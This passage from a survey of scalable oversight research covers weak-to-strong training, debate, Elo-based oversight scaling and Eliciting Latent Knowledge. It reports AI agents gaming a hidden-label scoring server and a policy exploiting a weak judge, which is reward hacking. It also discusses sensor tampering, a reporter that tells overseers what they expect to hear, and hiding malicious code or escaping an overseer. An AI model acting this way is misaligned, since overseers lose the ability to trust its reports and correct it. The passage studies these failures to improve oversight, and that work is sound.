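A more practical test of an explanation is whether a player can use it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, described engines' strategies in words and gave the descriptions to human and language-model players. They found that evaluating a strategy beyond its main line was important, that purely conceptual descriptions had limitations, and that language models were not an adequate substitute for human players in the evaluation.

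### Later attempts in science

Researchers who extract knowledge from scientific models can test it against new observations, which don't depend on the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that a mechanism found in a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model's computations may differ from the processes that generated its data.

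Goodfire, an interpretability company, took this approach with Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, the model's decisions depended mostly on patterns in fragment length. Goodfire built a simple classifier from these patterns, which generalised better to an independent group of patients than previously reported classes of biomarkers. That result supports fragment length as a sign of the disease, even if Goodfire is wrong about how the model works. Goodfire says clinical use depends on further validation.

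Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, searched much more broadly. They broke down the internal representations of models trained on abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into 4,285 features, and tested each one against 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. This makes 604,185 comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05 / 604,185, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. The 4,463 associations that passed involved 397 features.

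Of these associations, 69.3% replicated in new patients from the same institution and 74.3% at a second one. At a third, the researchers could test only the features from scans and reports, and 54.7% of those associations replicated. The best features' associations were somewhat stronger than those of markers from the medical literature and replicated more often in new patients (64.8% versus 41.2%).

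Many of the associations were already known, such as the link between cirrhosis and later liver cancer, which suggests the method is sound. The less familiar ones are harder to interpret. Holland and colleagues found that radiology reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the high-risk imaging features, so the models may be detecting signs that doctors don't usually record. But the diagnoses come from billing-style codes, which hospitals can enter late or wrongly, and even an association that replicates may reflect how hospitals treat patients rather than how a disease develops.

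Results from models of gene activity in single cells are mixed. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a compact, competitive algorithm for blood-cell development from one such model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) tested whether the attention weights in these models reveal which genes regulate others. The weights mostly reflected which genes are active together, which biologists can learn from the data without the model. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) attributes such mixed results to the basic limitation that interpretability research explains the model and not the world.

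## Supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters could learn from their mistakes because AlphaZero supplied the solutions. People who supervise a superhuman system have to judge answers they could not have produced, with nobody to check their judgements. *Scalable oversight* methods aim to make such supervision work. Researchers test these methods on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from a weak supervisor, let it judge or train a stronger model, and use the answers only to score the outcome.

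These tests use the reference to grade the oversight method. A high score on chess puzzles shows that the method works on chess puzzles, but anyone who uses it on a task without an answer key has to assume that it works equally well there. Deciding whether a million lines of code are safe to run is one such task.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

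PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 40%, the student scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 20 of the 40 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would get 0.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely with the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about a tenth.

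The chess task was to find the first move of a Lichess puzzle. Students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but could recover over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise much stronger systems. Burns and colleagues got better results by having the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models in all. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

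Students also learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires the hidden answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a similar effect, where adding more weak labels eventually eliminates the student's advantage even if the student is much larger than its supervisor.

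One remedy adds a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several variations on these experiments and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of this term.

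Weak labels are not the only obstacle when the student moves to a new kind of task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains models to predict preferences in one domain, tests them in another, and splits the shortfall in accuracy into two parts:

shortfall = (C_new − C_old) + (C_old − W_old)

C_new, C_old and W_old are all accuracies in the new domain. C_new is for a model trained on correct labels from that domain, C_old for one trained on correct labels from the old domain, and W_old for one trained on weak labels from the old domain. The difference C_old − W_old was 1.15 percentage points with ordinary weak-to-strong training and 0.23 with a method called ANCHOR. Much of ANCHOR's remaining shortfall was in C_new − C_old, which even a perfect supervisor in the old domain would not have removed.

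### Leaked and incomplete answers

The hidden answers are a fair test only if the method cannot discover them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat-preference task and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They never saw the hidden answers, but they could submit unlimited predictions to a server for scoring.

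Some agents used the server to work out the labels for the test examples they were least sure of. If changing one prediction raised the score, the new prediction had to be correct. Others trained many models with different random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess, so they didn't need the weak supervisor.

Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new data. The better one also worked on mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. They then tried another high-scoring method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough. Human researchers can overfit in the same way as the agents, but more slowly. Burns and colleagues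 checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

The answer key can also be incomplete. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) returned to chess puzzles with a filter that selects the weak labels most likely to be right. The table shows the share of new puzzles solved:

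| | OLMo2, 1B teaching 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B teaching 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 28.5% | 6.9% |
| Student, random weak labels | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Student, selected weak labels | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Student, official solutions | 54.5% | 39.9% |

The larger Qwen student did better with selected weak labels than with the official solutions, partly because some of the selected moves marked wrong in the answer key were good. Stockfish often rated them above the official solution, and 66.1% of them led to mate. When the researchers replaced these moves with the official ones, the student's score fell slightly, to 43.6%. This still beat the student trained on a normal sample of official solutions, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty alone does not explain the gain for a student of this size, because training on random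 weak labels for equally easy puzzles gave only 35.9%.

Published recovery figures are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student, which solved no puzzles, and report that the OLMo2 student recovered 76%. Burns and colleagues measure from the teacher's score, which would make the same result (41.5 − 28.5) / (54.5 − 28.5) = 50%.

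### Debate before a weaker judge

Other methods try to improve the supervisor's judgement. In *debate*, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. The idea is that a false claim should be easier to refute than to defend, so the judge can pick the right answer even if it couldn't find it alone. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which they assign a single model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

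*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks it tested. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who trusts the consultant is right only half the time. A judge who answers alone is a stronger baseline. Debate clearly beat it when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen, but helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

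*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

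Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. However, testing whether the critic is better than the judge is only possible on tasks with known correct answers. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without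 a critic and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters because nobody can tell when to stop training without the correct answers.

The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers could recognise this as a fault in the judging because they had an answer key; on a task without one, the critic might have been winning because it was right.

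Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two strong models work through their disagreement together and reports more accurate verdicts than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### Judges with prior beliefs

Human judges rarely start out neutral. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) studied people without expertise in ten scientific and technological topics, about half of whom started with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

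The debates corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

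Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did, and it could mislead them more often.

People who know that a system is usually right have another reason to accept its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would score 75% without checking anything, so a useful oversight method has to beat that. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants did their own research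 online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people assisted by a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. The participants had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This strategy improves the combined score as long as people know things the model does not, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

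### Oversight as a contest of skill

To predict how oversight will fare as the gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. Each has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − overseer) / 400))

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of beating one rated 400 points higher. Skill in a particular game may not grow at the same rate as general ability, so the researchers had language models play four games and fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability. In debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, general ability helped the attacker more than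 the overseer.

They then calculated the success rate of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but overseers have a 400-point advantage against opponents of equal ability. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 200 points ahead each time and succeeds with probability 0.76, or 0.76² ≈ 58% overall. With three steps, the total falls to about 56%, because every step has to succeed.

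For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. A judge who tosses a coin would be right in half of the debates, while random players almost never win the other games, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. All four figures are extrapolations from single games, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once the step below it succeeds.

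### A reporter that learns what people would conclude

A supervisor who cannot judge a model's answer might instead ask what the model represents about the situation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model to answer such questions could fail.

In their example, a *predictor* forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that the video looks fine whatever happens. The video doesn't show the tampering, but the predictor may represent it, since it has to predict the fake image. The developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" They train it on cases where people can work out the answer.

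Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly and the predictor is accurate, so they earn the same training score no matter how many examples of this kind are added.

The simulator scores better than an accurate translator when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a fake image fools them in 10. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches 9,990. If developers remove every doubtful case, the translator can at best tie, and the difference appears only after training, when the planner finds a form of tampering that nobody can detect.

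The same could happen with a reporter attached to AlphaZero and trained on positions that grandmasters judge correctly. In the position where AlphaZero withdraws its queen from the attack, a translator would call the retreat strong, but a simulator would call it a mistake because most grandmasters would. In chess, playing out the game or searching deeper might settle which judgment is right.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

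Developers could penalise complicated reporters, hoping that reading a fact from the activations is simpler than simulating a person. This works if the predictor stores the fact in a form close to human concepts. If the predictor models the world very differently, translating its concepts may be harder than predicting what a person would say.

Another proposal is that training could reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations, since a simulator ignores everything in them that people can't see. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, gives a counterexample in *ELK prize results*, its review of proposals. Suppose a person watching the video would give tampering a 5% chance. The simulator can use the activations as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" in 5% of such cases. Its answers then depend on the activations but still contain no information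 about tampering.

Consistency checks have a similar weakness, since a simulated person with a coherent false belief gives consistent answers. Rewarding confidence doesn't help either if the simulated person is confident.

A more empirical reply is to train a probe for correctness on easy cases, where the labels are reliable, and apply it to hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used such a probe as their filter. It estimates from the weak teacher's final-layer activations whether the teacher's answer is right. They trained it on a widely used set of mathematics problems and applied it, without retraining, to harder competition problems. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher about 83% of the time. Of the answers it selected for training, 69% were correct.

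The benefit to students was smaller than one would expect from these figures. On another set of competition problems, students trained on the selected answers achieved 89–92% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, but students trained on randomly chosen answers already achieved 73–85%. The probe also became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so what it learned was partly specific to the format.

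These results show that a signal of correctness can carry over from easier problems to harder ones of the same type. But the harder problems had answer keys, so a probe that had learned whether an expert would accept an answer could score as well as one that had learned whether the answer was true. The probe also read the weak teacher's activations, whereas a reporter has to read the stronger system's.

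To separate the two, researchers need cases where they know the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues measured how often students repeated their supervisor's mistakes, and larger students repeated fewer of them. In another experiment, they used linear probes trained on correct labels to measure how easily the right answer could be read from a model. Probe accuracy was 72% on the original model and 78% on the model trained on weak labels, so training had made the right answer easier to read even though some of the weak labels were wrong.

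This is the best evidence here against the simulator, but Burns and colleagues give a reason for caution. There is no particular reason to think their large models had learned how a small language model errs. Future systems that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting human errors, and those errors may be much easier for them to imitate.

### Whether the results will carry over

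The optimistic view is that the supervisor only needs to indicate which of the strong model's existing abilities to use. The chess results with random weak labels fit this view well. If those labels were about as accurate as the Qwen teacher's test answers, more than nine in ten were wrong, yet the largest student went from solving no puzzles to solving 38.1%. It must have learned mainly that the task was to give a good chess move in a certain format.

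A student model can outperform its supervisor without having learned the task from human examples. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels, and the student clearly outperformed AlexNet.

A growing range of tasks has reliable answers. Proof assistants, for instance, can supply correct labels where an unaided person would be wrong or unable to answer. These labels penalize a reporter that simulates an unaided person.

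A sceptic would reply that these labels do not count against a reporter that simulates a person *with* a proof assistant. Better tools increase the number of cases where the translator and the simulator must agree, but the two can still differ in other cases. Questions such as whether a plan would harm people are also among the least likely to get an exact checker.

Theoretical work on weak-to-strong training assumes much of what is in dispute, so it does not settle the matter. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains how weak labels can bring out a model's latent knowledge, assuming the model already has knowledge relevant to the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the earlier training data contained a detectable signal about the task, and derives that performance improves early and then reaches a ceiling that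 depends on the supervisor's errors. Neither result covers knowledge that a system has but that its training did not lead it to connect with human questions.

The experimental results are also weakest for human preferences, where naive training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The hidden "correct" answers in this setting are themselves human judgements, so even a model with a perfect score might be predicting what people will approve of rather than reporting what is good.

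The disagreement is about whether the truth or the human error is easier to learn from human labels when a model can represent both. The chess network Maia-2 would be suitable for testing this, because it imitates weak players while its activations retain information about better moves. An experimenter could train a reporter on those activations, using a club player's verdicts on simple endgames as labels, and then score it only on endgames that the player misjudges, with a tablebase supplying the correct answers. If the reporter matched the tablebase, the result would support the optimists on the point where the experiments with small supervisors are weakest. If it matched the player, developers would have a working example of a human simulator on which to test their remedies.
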